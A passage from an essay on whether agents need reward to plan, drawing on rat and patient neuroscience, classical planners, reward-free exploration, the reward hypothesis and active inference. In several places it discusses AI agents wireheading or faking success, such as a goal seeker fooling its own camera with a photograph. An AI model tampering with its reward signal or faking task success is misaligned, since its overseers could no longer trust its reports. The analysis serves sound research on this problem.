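
James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever to receive a brief electric current through an electrode implanted in the brain. When the electrode was in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. They soon stopped when the experimenters switched the current off.

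The electrode bypasses whatever normally produces reward, much as a photograph under the cup robot's camera bypasses real cups. The reward still depended on what the rat did, because current arrived only when it pressed the lever, so pressing was better than anything else it could do. To imitate the jammed counter, Olds and Milner would have had to deliver the same current whatever the rat did. Pressing a lever also requires no planning, because a table of learned values would produce the same behaviour, including the quick stop.

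The current may have felt good to the rat, or it may have produced an urge to press again without any pleasure, and the pressing alone can't show which. Later experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, gave researchers a reason to take seriously the possibility of an urge without pleasure.

### Mice that can't make dopamine

The dominant theory in the 1980s was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, as *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts. Kent Berridge tested this by filming rats' faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape when they dislike it. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, added a new study of animals with depleted dopamine, and concluded that dopamine is responsible for neither pleasure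 nor learning about rewards. They proposed that it supplies "incentive salience", which makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks because it needn't be conscious, and contrast it with "liking".

*Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes how Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice without dopamine by deleting the gene for an enzyme needed to make it. The mice seem normal at birth, but they eat and move less and less and die at about three weeks. L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, keeps them alive. Restoring dopamine to a tenth of its normal level in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain, is enough for them to feed normally.

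*Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment on mice that lacked dopamine and barely moved, so they couldn't show what they had learned. Researchers gave them caffeine, which made them active without restoring any dopamine, and let them explore a T-shaped maze with food in it. On a later day, after L-dopa had restored their dopamine, the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice without dopamine can like rewards and learn about them but can't seek them.

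Other findings complicate the "wanting" account. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine did not alter animals' food preferences when the food took little or no work to get. When the preferred food took more work, more dopamine made the animals work harder for it. These results suggest that dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a reward, but not which rewards it prefers.

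The claim about learning is also in dispute. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* reports that the field now generally links dopamine with both wanting and learning. In the standard theory of its role in learning, dopamine activity carries a prediction error, the difference between outcome and expectation that a Q-learner also uses to update its values. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. At first the sound predicts nothing, so the error is 1 and the value of the sound goes up. Once the sound fully predicts the cheese, the error is 0 when the cheese arrives, though the cheese is still worth 1. So even the theory that ties dopamine most closely to reinforcement learning doesn't treat dopamine as the reward. On this theory, an animal without dopamine would lose the error signal it learns from but might keep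 both its reward function and the values it had already learned.

A mouse that starves beside its food still likes food and can still learn where it is, so it is not a clear example of an agent without reward. Its impairment seems to lie somewhere between valuing food and going to get it.

### A nasty lever becomes attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports the animal experiment that bears most directly on stored reward. (This is Mike Robinson; Terry Robinson co-wrote the 1998 review.) Twelve rats learned that when a certain metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats could neither trigger nor prevent the squirts. They learned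 to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 squirts, the researchers gave the rats an injection that imitates severe salt deficiency, a state that laboratory rats never normally experience. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they responded with the tongue and paw movements that rats make for sugar. Some days afterwards, when their sodium was back to normal, they lost much of their interest in the lever.

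Every value the rats had stored for that lever was bad. If they had acted on stored values, as a Q-learner does, they would have kept away until they had tasted the salt in their new state and found it good. Instead, they must have remembered what the lever predicted, a salty taste, and valued that taste afresh. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the body's state enters as a factor κ:

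attraction = (learned reward + log κ) + γ × V(next situation).

In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If the learned reward is −2 and we ignore the last term, a salt deficiency that raises κ to 20 adds about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, and the attraction becomes +1. But κ has to apply specifically to salt, because a general boost would have made the third lever attractive too. We can use the formula to describe the brain's correct adjustment, but not to explain how the brain picked out the right cue.

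This result counts against theories in which an animal acts only on stored values. A pure reinforcement learner could still behave like these rats if its reward function took the state of the body as an input. Dolan and Dayan treat rewards this way when they note that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The rat would then resemble the planner that applies the reward rule directly to each imagined outcome, which is the planner the slogan describes best.

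The rats may not have been planning, however, because nibbling the lever had never brought them salt. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Dolan and Dayan describe a conflicting result, in which rats learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for salty water. When the rats were later short of salt, they pressed more than rats trained with plain water, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. Robinson and Berridge think that in cases like this the lever had become a cue for salt. If they are right, the immediate change in behavior comes from a system that attracts animals to cues, and deliberate choices change only after the animals have tasted salt while deprived of it.

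### Working for food that is no longer wanted

Rats can also keep working for an outcome after it has lost its value. In experiments that Dolan and Dayan review, rats learn to press a lever for food, the experimenters make the food unpalatable, and the rats are then given the lever but no food. After moderate training they press less, which suggests that they have the food in mind. After long training with one lever and one food, they press as much as before. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed after moderate training and a habit after long training.

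Damage to two neighbouring parts of the rat's frontal cortex has opposite effects. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area ignore the change in the food's value even after little training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic area respond to it even after a lot. So an injury can stop the current value of an outcome from guiding an action without stopping the action. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that people, like uninjured rats, ignore such a change after long training.

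The overtrained rat behaves like a Q-learner with a frozen table. It isn't comparing outcomes, so it is no counterexample to the slogan either.

### Patients who act when somebody asks them to

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described a patient who became almost completely inactive after a wasp sting. He wasn't weak or paralysed, and his intellect was surprisingly intact, but he said his mind was empty. A second patient, poisoned by carbon monoxide, did nothing unprompted but acted properly when told to. Both seemed to have small areas of damage in the globus pallidus on each side of the brain. The globus pallidus is part of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that also includes the striatum. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit.

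*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, a review by a neurologist who treated such patients, describes further cases. A young woman's parents left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest and found her still there after sunset. Another day she got badly sunburnt because she stayed where she was after the shade of her umbrella had moved. A 60-year-old professor, who used to start work at three in the morning, would sit silently in front of his doctor until asked a question, then answer briefly and to the point. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking about nothing at all. He still taught a little, as a routine, and said that he did things only because he ought to, "without any liking or enthusiasm".

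A loss of reward may not fully explain these people's behaviour. If it did, a request would supply the missing goal and they would then pursue it normally, but the review reports that prompting sometimes fails. The patients' emotions are also flat, and some have compulsions that nobody prompts, such as having to count until they reach a multiple of nine. The professor did very badly on a card-sorting test that requires working out a hidden rule, so not all of his reasoning was intact. A request may also bring its own rewards, such as the end of an awkward silence.

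In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were off medication. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the instructions said. In the other, the amount of money they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

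The patients with auto-activation deficit and those with Parkinson's followed the instructions equally well, and their skin responded to the money in the same way. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when there was more money to be won. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage in auto-activation deficit disconnects action from the evaluation of rewards. If so, these patients still had something like a reward model, and the fault lay in its link to action. That makes them a poor match for the MAXINT edit, which damages the evaluation itself.

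Squeezing harder for more money may have little to do with planning. *How the brain translates money into force* found that healthy people do it even when the amount appears too briefly for them to report it. The failure to do it also isn't specific to this kind of brain damage. *Why Don't You Try Harder?* found that depressed patients didn't squeeze harder for more money either, although emotional arousal did increase their force, and they felt they had tried harder when more was at stake.

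In some patients, the evaluation of reward may itself be faulty. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied a very rare case, a man with profound apathy and damage to the globus pallidus on both sides. Eye-movement tests showed that he was insensitive to reward, and dopamine treatment reversed this. One case isn't conclusive, and dopamine treatment doesn't relieve apathy in everyone. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports that apathy can persist despite adequate dopamine treatment. It can also occur alongside impulsive behaviour that doctors link to too much dopamine.

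### High test scores and bad decisions

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, has almost the opposite effect. These patients start plenty of things. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of this region in an operation for a tumour. His intelligence scores stayed well above average, and he could reason sensibly about problems an examiner put to him. But in his own life he went bankrupt in a risky business venture, lost one job after another, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

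Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues turned this into a laboratory task in 1994. Players pick cards from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but lose players money overall because of occasional large penalties. The other two pay $50 a card and leave players with a net gain. Healthy people gradually moved to the second pair, while the patients kept returning to the first. Damasio proposed that the patients lacked the bodily feelings that warn other people off bad options.

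Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah challenged that explanation in 2005. In the original task, the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players learn to prefer them and then have to reverse that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble reversing a preference after experience has shown it to be wrong.

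EVR in the restaurant is probably the nearest thing in neurology to a planner whose options have nearly tied. He could list the considerations but lacked whatever would have settled the choice. He still had preferences, some of them ruinous, so his ranking was distorted or slow rather than absent. Brain scans also link this region to value. Dolan and Dayan describe a study in which people learned two actions that led to different foods, then ate one food until they wanted no more. Activity in a neighbouring region fell for the action that led to that food. But Dolan and Dayan describe the region's role in value as complex, and nobody has shown that it holds a single score for every outcome.

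### Heroin, and the people who refuse it

The commenter who coined the slogan offered heroin addiction as a case in which people's protections against self-tampering fail. It is a fair example of interference with reward, but it doesn't illustrate a loss of planning, because a person addicted to heroin may spend the whole day working out how to get money, find a dealer and avoid the police. Heroin raises the value of one outcome far above the others, so it is closer to the taped button than to the MAXINT edit.

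The incentive-sensitization theory of addiction holds that drugs make the brain's "wanting" system oversensitive, so that cues for the drug produce intense craving whether or not the person enjoys the drug. Pleasure alone doesn't explain addiction well. If dopamine were pleasure and drugs made the dopamine system more sensitive, people would need less of the drug to get the same enjoyment. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* remarks that nobody thinks "more pleasure, less drug" describes addiction. Robinson and Berridge argue that if a bodily state can make rats crave a cue for something disgusting, a changed brain could produce much stronger craving for a cue for something pleasant. That is an extrapolation, since none of their rats took an addictive drug.

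Berridge and Aldridge put the same idea in terms borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They distinguish how good someone expects an outcome to be, how strongly the person chooses it, how good it feels at the time and how good it seems in memory. A cue can bring on a relapse by raising only the strength of the choice. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* summarises a rival theory by Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, in which drug-taking begins as a voluntary action, becomes a habit and ends as a compulsion, so that a long-term user resembles the overtrained rat.

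Many people turn down heroin although they expect it to feel wonderful. This seems to conflict with the view that people maximise reward. One response is that learning from reward during a lifetime can't fully explain human motivation, and that evolution must have directly fixed some of what people care about.

A reinforcement learner needn't want a drug it hasn't tried. Before the first dose, a person judges taking the drug by values learned from ordinary life, which may make becoming an addict look terrible. The first dose changes those values, and a second dose then looks better. Understanding exactly how heroin works wouldn't change them in the same way. The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world avoids the tile for a similar reason when it scores the future with its current reward function.

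People might also refuse heroin because it brings withdrawal, debt and illness. Even a pure reward maximiser might refuse it for those reasons if it looked far enough ahead. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to see people turn down a pleasure that was free, harmless and available for ever, and no real drug is like that. So refusing heroin is compatible with the view that people are reinforcement learners, though it does count against the cruder view that understanding a source of reward is enough to make somebody want it.

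### What in the brain might be the reward function

None of these cases shows what the human reward function is, if there is one. De Font-Reaulx argues that the question is hard because reward must be simple enough for the brain to produce innately and learn from, but must also be what people are ultimately trying to get.

One answer is that reward consists of innate signals set off by things like rich food, sex and bodily harm. A banknote then has value only because of what it leads to. This answer meets the first demand but not the second, because it reduces science and love to roundabout ways of setting off the signals and implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button like the one Olds and Milner gave their rats. In the salt experiment, the same taste was also bad one day and good two days later, so the innate rule, if there is one, can't attach a fixed number to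 each stimulus.

A second answer, which de Font-Reaulx finds in work by Juechems and Summerfield (2019), is that reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This fits what people say they want. But people presumably learn these goals, and learning requires something to aim at. If that is the goal itself, people would need to have the goal before they could learn it. Proving a theorem also plays a very different role in the mind from tasting sugar.

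De Font-Reaulx's own answer is that reward signals are evidence about an underlying value. The mind tries to get this "basic value" and learns about it from the signals, much as it learns from the retina how far away an object is. On this view, pleasure from a drug or an electrode is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it comes from can discount it. Reasoning can also change a valuation directly. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

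This accounts well for people who refuse heroin, but it is less convincing about those who take it, many of whom know what the drug does and crave it anyway. A defender could answer that illusions also persist after people see through them. But people rarely act on an illusion they have seen through, and addicts often act on their cravings. The proposal also allows for learning to go wrong when the signal is biased. De Font-Reaulx notes that if healthy eating has basic value and sweetness is the signal, the learner's values may never become accurate.

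The patients raise a different problem. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. In Schmidt's patients, larger sums of money produced a normal skin response but no increase in hand force. Either their brains still represented basic value but it no longer affected action, or the skin response was never a sign of basic value, and the definition doesn't settle which. The dopamine experiments show that "liking", "wanting" and learning can be separated in a similar way, and some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, think the brain uses several training signals. The slogan assumes that an agent has a single quantity with all these functions, so applying it to a brain would first require specifying which quantity had gone flat.

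## Planning from goals, and whether a goal is a reward under another name

In the 2015 thread, eli_sennesh granted that planning algorithms tied more closely to states of the world don't need a reward gradient. Such algorithms are nearly as old as artificial intelligence. They start with a description of the current state of the world, a description of the desired state and a list of possible actions, then search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the desired one. A participant in *Google may be trying to take over the world* had suggested a version for problems like finding a cure for cancer. A program would learn a model of the world and then look for an input that puts the model into the desired state, but it would have no means of acting on the real world.

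### Fetching one cup

Suppose the cup robot has no counter and no points. One dirty cup stands in the canteen, and the robot, which is at the junction, has to bring it to the kitchen. Doors connect the junction to the kitchen, the junction to the hallway, and the hallway to the canteen. A classical planner, the simplest kind, assumes that it knows the starting situation and that every action has a certain outcome. It describes a situation as a list of facts, here "robot at the junction" and "cup in the canteen". The goal is also a fact, "cup in the kitchen". The planner knows three kinds of action:

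| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from room X to adjoining room Y | Robot in X | Robot in Y | Robot in X |
| Pick up the cup in room X | Robot in X, cup in X | Cup on the tray | Cup in X |
| Put down the cup in room X | Robot in X, cup on the tray | Cup in X | Cup on the tray |

The planner first checks the starting situation, which fails the goal test. The robot can only move from the junction to the kitchen or the hallway, and neither resulting situation passes. From the kitchen it can only go back, which leads to a situation the planner has already checked. From the hallway it can go on to the canteen and pick up the cup there.

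The planner continues like this, trying every sequence of one action, then two, then three. Within six actions it can reach 12 situations, all of which fail the test. With a seventh action it finds one that passes. The plan is to go through the hallway to the canteen, pick up the cup, return through the hallway and the junction to the kitchen, and put the cup down. The planner has already tried every shorter sequence, so no shorter plan exists.

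This procedure uses no reward, so a jammed counter can't affect it. But the MAXINT edit still has an equivalent for goals, because the planner needs some outcomes to pass the goal test and others to fail. If someone edits the test so that every situation passes, the starting situation passes too, and the planner returns a plan with no actions. If the edited test fails every situation, the planner searches all 20 possible situations and reports that there is no plan.

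### Finding the way without a score

Trying everything soon becomes impractical. With ten cups and a tray that could hold them all, there would be about 39 million situations. Hector Geffner's *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes how planners avoid this by solving an easier problem and using its solution as a guide. One common simplification ignores the last column of the table, so nothing ever stops being true. A robot that has moved from the junction to the hallway then counts as being in both places.

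In this easier world, fetching the cup takes only five actions, because after picking it up in the canteen the robot is also still at the junction and can step straight into the kitchen. The estimated distance to the goal is five at the start. It stays at five in the hallway and the canteen, then falls by one with each action from picking up the cup onwards. The planner computes these estimates, which guide it towards the goal, from only the goal and the table of actions.

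Another method ignores the distance to the goal and looks for novelty. In its simplest form, the search keeps a situation only if it makes some fact true for the first time. This rule is too strict for the cup robot. It would discard the situation in which the robot carries the cup back into the hallway, because the robot has been in the hallway before and the cup was already on the tray. A search that looks for new pairs of facts keeps that situation and finds the plan. According to Geffner, pairs are enough for most standard test problems when the goal is a single fact.

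Geffner calls programs like these solvers and contrasts them with learners. A learner uses experience to build a function that quickly answers problems like those it has met, while a solver works out an answer to each new problem from a model, without training. He compares the novelty search with DQN, a deep Q-learning program, on Atari games. They play about equally well, but DQN needs a lot of training and then moves at once, while the search needs no training and takes about half a second to compute each move. The search plans only partly without reward, since it uses novelty to decide which situations to explore but chooses between the paths it has found by the points they earn in the game.

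Solvers need a model. In the cup example, a person wrote down the facts and the effects of each action. Geffner considered it an open challenge for a program to learn these from images on a screen.

### Exploring first and choosing later

An agent can also gather the information it needs for planning before anyone tells it what to plan for, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats seemed to learn the maze before they found food there. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. In the first, the agent explores for a number of runs without receiving any reward. In the second, it gets a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has already collected.

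They proved that, with high probability, the agent can do this for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the data. The number of exploratory runs it needs grows roughly as

S²AH⁵/ε²,

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the length of a run, and ε how far the policy's return may fall short of the best possible. They also proved that no method can do better than S²AH²/ε² in general. An agent that knows its one reward function in advance needs about SAH²/ε² runs. So if there are 100 situations, preparing for every possible reward can take at least about 100 times as many runs as preparing for one.

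The agent doesn't have to visit every situation. If even the best policy for reaching a room gets there only once in a million runs, whatever is in the room can hardly change the expected return.

To explore efficiently, the agent needs a reason to go to one place and not another, so Jin and colleagues' algorithm creates its own rewards. For each situation and each step of the run, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that situation at that step and 0 for everything else, then uses an existing reinforcement learning method to find policies that reach that situation. With four rooms and runs of ten steps, it would create 40 such rewards. It then runs a random mixture of these policies, records where each action leads, and builds a model from the records.

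"Reward-free" means free of external reward, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it. The algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) generates its own "exploration-driven reward function". *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes an explorer that tries directly to reduce the error in its value estimates for any policy under any reward. These agents can explore purposefully without external reward, but they aren't pure reinforcement learners in the sense the slogan requires, because their designers have given them a second objective. If the reward function they receive in the second phase is constant, all their policies earn the same total reward, since every run is equally long.

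### Storing where actions lead

The agents that Menezes and colleagues used to simulate latent learning stored how often they expected to visit each place, separately from the reward there. This is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For the original cup robot, whose run ends in the kitchen or the canteen, the discounted visits with γ = 0.9 are:

| Action at the junction | Kitchen | Hallway | Canteen |
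|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each entry by the number of cups in that room gives the same values as before, 2 for turning left and 4.5 for turning right. If the caretaker moves all the cups into the kitchen, the values become 7 and 0, and the robot can switch doors without new training or a search through its options.

The agent can fill in this table with the Q-learning formula, using "1 if I am in this room, otherwise 0" in place of the reward. It needs no outside reward, but the entries depend on how it has been behaving. If the robot has always walked past a storeroom off the hallway, the storeroom's entry is 0, and putting 20 cups in there would add nothing to the value of turning right. If somebody locks the canteen, the robot will keep expecting to get in until it has relearned the entry. An agent with a full model could replan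 immediately in both cases.

In goal-conditioned learning, the agent's policy has two inputs, the current situation and a goal, so one network can learn to reach many goals. If the robot sets out for the canteen but ends up in the storeroom, the training program can relabel the attempt as a successful trip to the storeroom. The network can then learn from almost any journey, although nobody has said that the storeroom is worth visiting. Many versions still train with a reward, but the program computes it by checking whether the place reached matches the goal. Others train the network to imitate the actions that led to wherever the agent ended up.

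In June 2025, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which applies planning with goals to real robots. Its main network learned to predict missing parts of more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms to train a model that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Neither stage used reward. To give the robot a task, someone shows it a photograph of the desired result. The program tries many short sequences of actions in its model and favours those whose predicted result is closest to the photograph in the network's internal representation. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again.

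The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. These tasks needed extra photographs of the intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. Still, the robot chose its movements by comparing predicted outcomes, without ever having received a reward for good ones.

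### The objection that these agents have a reward after all

One could reasonably object that these agents have rewards that their designers have merely renamed. V-JEPA 2 scores each plan by its distance from the photograph. Jin and colleagues' explorer gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching a room. Even the classical planner's goal test has two results, which we could write as 1 and 0.

Curt Welch (2011) made this objection in a post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He was responding to a paper by Daniel Dewey, which proposed agents that learn what to value as an alternative to agents that maximise reward. Welch agreed that reward maximisers would start wireheading if they became too intelligent. But he thought that any working version of Dewey's agents would also have to be a reward maximiser, differing only in its algorithm.

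A classical planner's goal can be translated exactly into a reward. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the kitchen, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the seven-action plan has a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A plan with two wasted actions has a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and a plan that never succeeds has a return of 0. A planner that tries short plans first therefore chooses the same plan as one that maximises this return.

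We can also translate in the other direction. Geffner notes that planning problems with uncertain outcomes come in two forms, one with goals to reach at the lowest cost and one with discounted rewards to collect. To turn rewards into a goal, replace discounting with a chance of 1 − γ, after each step, that the run moves to a final situation called "finished". Make reaching "finished" the goal, and let each step cost M − r, where r is the old reward and M is a number larger than any reward. The chance that the run is still going after t steps is γᵗ, so the expected total cost is

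M/(1 − γ) − the old expected return.

The first term is the same for every plan, so the plan that minimizes the whole expression is the one with the highest return. If being able to translate one into the other showed that a goal is really a reward, it would also show that a reward is really a goal.

A yes-or-no goal carries less information than most rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives the example of a grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid. If the task is only to reach the flag as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish between an agent that walks into the fire and one that stays where it started, because both have failed. A reward function can rank one failure as worse than the other.

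### Where the agent keeps its goal

The usual reply is that the goal is part of the planner's description of the world and doesn't arrive through a channel. If someone cuts the cable from the camera's cup counter, "cup in the kitchen" is still in the planner's memory, and the robot can keep planning to achieve it.

The reply is correct, but it separates stored preferences from received ones, which isn't quite the same as separating goals from rewards. A planner with a frozen reward model also keeps its ranking after someone cuts the cable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses of "received" reward: the agent may compute the reward from what it observes, or an outside observer may supply it. A goal test fits the first sense. The slogan about reward gradients is most plausible for an agent that has no standard of its own to use when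 the external reward goes wrong.

What the goal refers to also matters. Suppose the robot's goal is for the cup to be in the kitchen, and its model correctly predicts that holding a photograph in front of the camera won't move the cup. Then no plan that relies on the photograph passes the goal test. Someone else could still fool the robot with a photograph, but the robot has no reason to fool itself. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker did fake its success, because its goal was a condition on its own observations. A robot whose goal is a photograph, like Meta's, also has a goal about its observations. If its model could predict the effect of holding a copy of the photograph up to its camera, that plan would score very well.

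In principle, then, a designer should define goals in terms of the world, not observations. One participant in the 2014 thread doubted whether this is possible with a learned model, because the guarantees for idealised learners cover their predictions and not the model's internal workings. Such a model might predict button presses perfectly without containing anything a designer could identify as a person, or as what that person wants. The classical planner avoids this problem only because a human wrote "cup" and "kitchen" into it. Meta's researchers avoided it by specifying the goal with a photograph, which makes the goal depend on observations again.

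Formal work on reinforcement learning doesn't always assume a reward channel either. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers rewards that the agent never perceives, a setting in which the agent can't learn to do well without certain assumptions about the reward function. A jammed signal can't affect the goal if there is no channel, but the agent also loses its evidence about what the goal is.

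### Whether every goal can be written as a reward

The translation worked for a cup in a kitchen. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, made a much more general claim in 2004, which people now call the reward hypothesis. He proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list this among three assumptions that have shaped the field. (It is a claim about goals. The later "reward is enough" hypothesis is a claim about where intelligence comes from.)

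*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel and six colleagues, had tested part of the claim. In its setup, Alice wants Bob, a reward-maximising agent, to do a task. Reward is the language she uses to describe the task, and the question is whether there are tasks it can't describe. The paper considers only Markov rewards, which depend on the current situation and action (and perhaps the next situation) but not on anything earlier.

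Such rewards can't express every task. Suppose a cleaning robot goes back and forth forever between the kitchen and the canteen, wiping the tables in each with either a red cloth or a blue one. For hygiene, it must use a different cloth in each room. Two of its four policies are acceptable: red in the kitchen and blue in the canteen, or the reverse.

No reward makes both acceptable policies worth 10 and the other two worth less. A policy's value is the reward for its cloth in the kitchen plus the reward for its cloth in the canteen. Together, the two acceptable policies use each cloth once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones, red in both rooms and blue in both rooms. The two pairs must therefore have the same total value. If the acceptable policies are worth 10 each, the unacceptable ones also add up to 20, so they can't both be worth less than 10. Letting one acceptable policy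 be worth more than the other doesn't help, because the totals would still be equal.

The paper gives a second example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. An agent may go north forever, or south, east or west, but it may not change direction. No Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

Such cases aren't rare. Abel and his colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random in small simulated environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and checked whether any reward could single them out. In nearly all their tests, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

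Some memory would solve the cleaning robot's problem. If the description of the current situation included the cloth the robot used in the last room, a reward of 1 for changing cloths would be enough. A classical planner would need the same addition, because its goal test can't check a fact that its description leaves out. Goals and rewards are both limited to what the agent keeps track of, so the cloth rule doesn't show that goals can do something rewards can't.

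### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to be true of it. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
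- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same experience to the beginning of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

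The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that a utility function u gives every history a score. This already provides a reward of a sort, because each step can earn the amount by which it changes the score:

reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it).

But this reward can depend on everything that has happened, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend only on the latest experience. The discount factor may then vary from one experience to another.

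Under the fifth axiom, an earlier experience can weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it. The cloth rule breaks this axiom because blue is better in the canteen after red in the kitchen, and red is better after blue.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose the robot must carry as many cups as possible while breaking no more than half a cup a day on average. Plan A carries three cups and breaks none. Plan B carries five but breaks one, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot follows its plan only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise stays at home. A then carries 1.5 cups on average and breaks none, while B carries 2.5 and breaks half a cup, which is within the limit. B is now better, although the coin affects both plans in the same way. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on averages can also violate continuity.

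People do set limits like this for machines, and they may not care that the limits violate a theorem's axioms. Completeness isn't obviously a requirement of reason, since somebody may have no view about how to trade justice against mercy. One could still say that such goals are irrational and that the hypothesis was never meant to cover them. Bowling and colleagues state what a person has to accept in order to believe the hypothesis, but they don't claim that all goals satisfy the axioms.

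Designers who don't accept the axioms can use more than one reward. To express the cloth rule, they could give a red point for each use of the red cloth and a blue point for each use of the blue one, and accept only policies that earn enough of both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be picked out with several rewards. An agent that needs two totals isn't a pure reinforcement learner as the slogan defines one, because its preferences don't come from a single number.

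Where the axioms hold, the theorem establishes that a suitable reward function exists, but not that the agent contains that function, receives its output or would notice if the output stopped. In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues suggest that any system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". Such an implicit reward is a description of the agent's preferences, so nobody can block it without changing those preferences.

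### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory that is meant to do without reward. An agent's model of what it will observe gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make those predictions come true. In 2009, Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel used the approach on a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They said they had no need for the notions of reward, value or utility.

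Critics reply that this only changes the notation. If the cup robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 to ending the morning with a full tray and 0.1 to an empty one, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.11 and −2.30. A reinforcement learner given these logarithms as rewards will rank the two outcomes in the same order and by the same margin. The reverse calculation turns any bounded reward into a set of probabilities. Friston and his colleagues themselves reported that their agents' behaviour matched what reinforcement learning would produce.

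But in current versions of the theory, an agent's score for a plan has two parts:

score = expected log probability of the observations + expected information gain.

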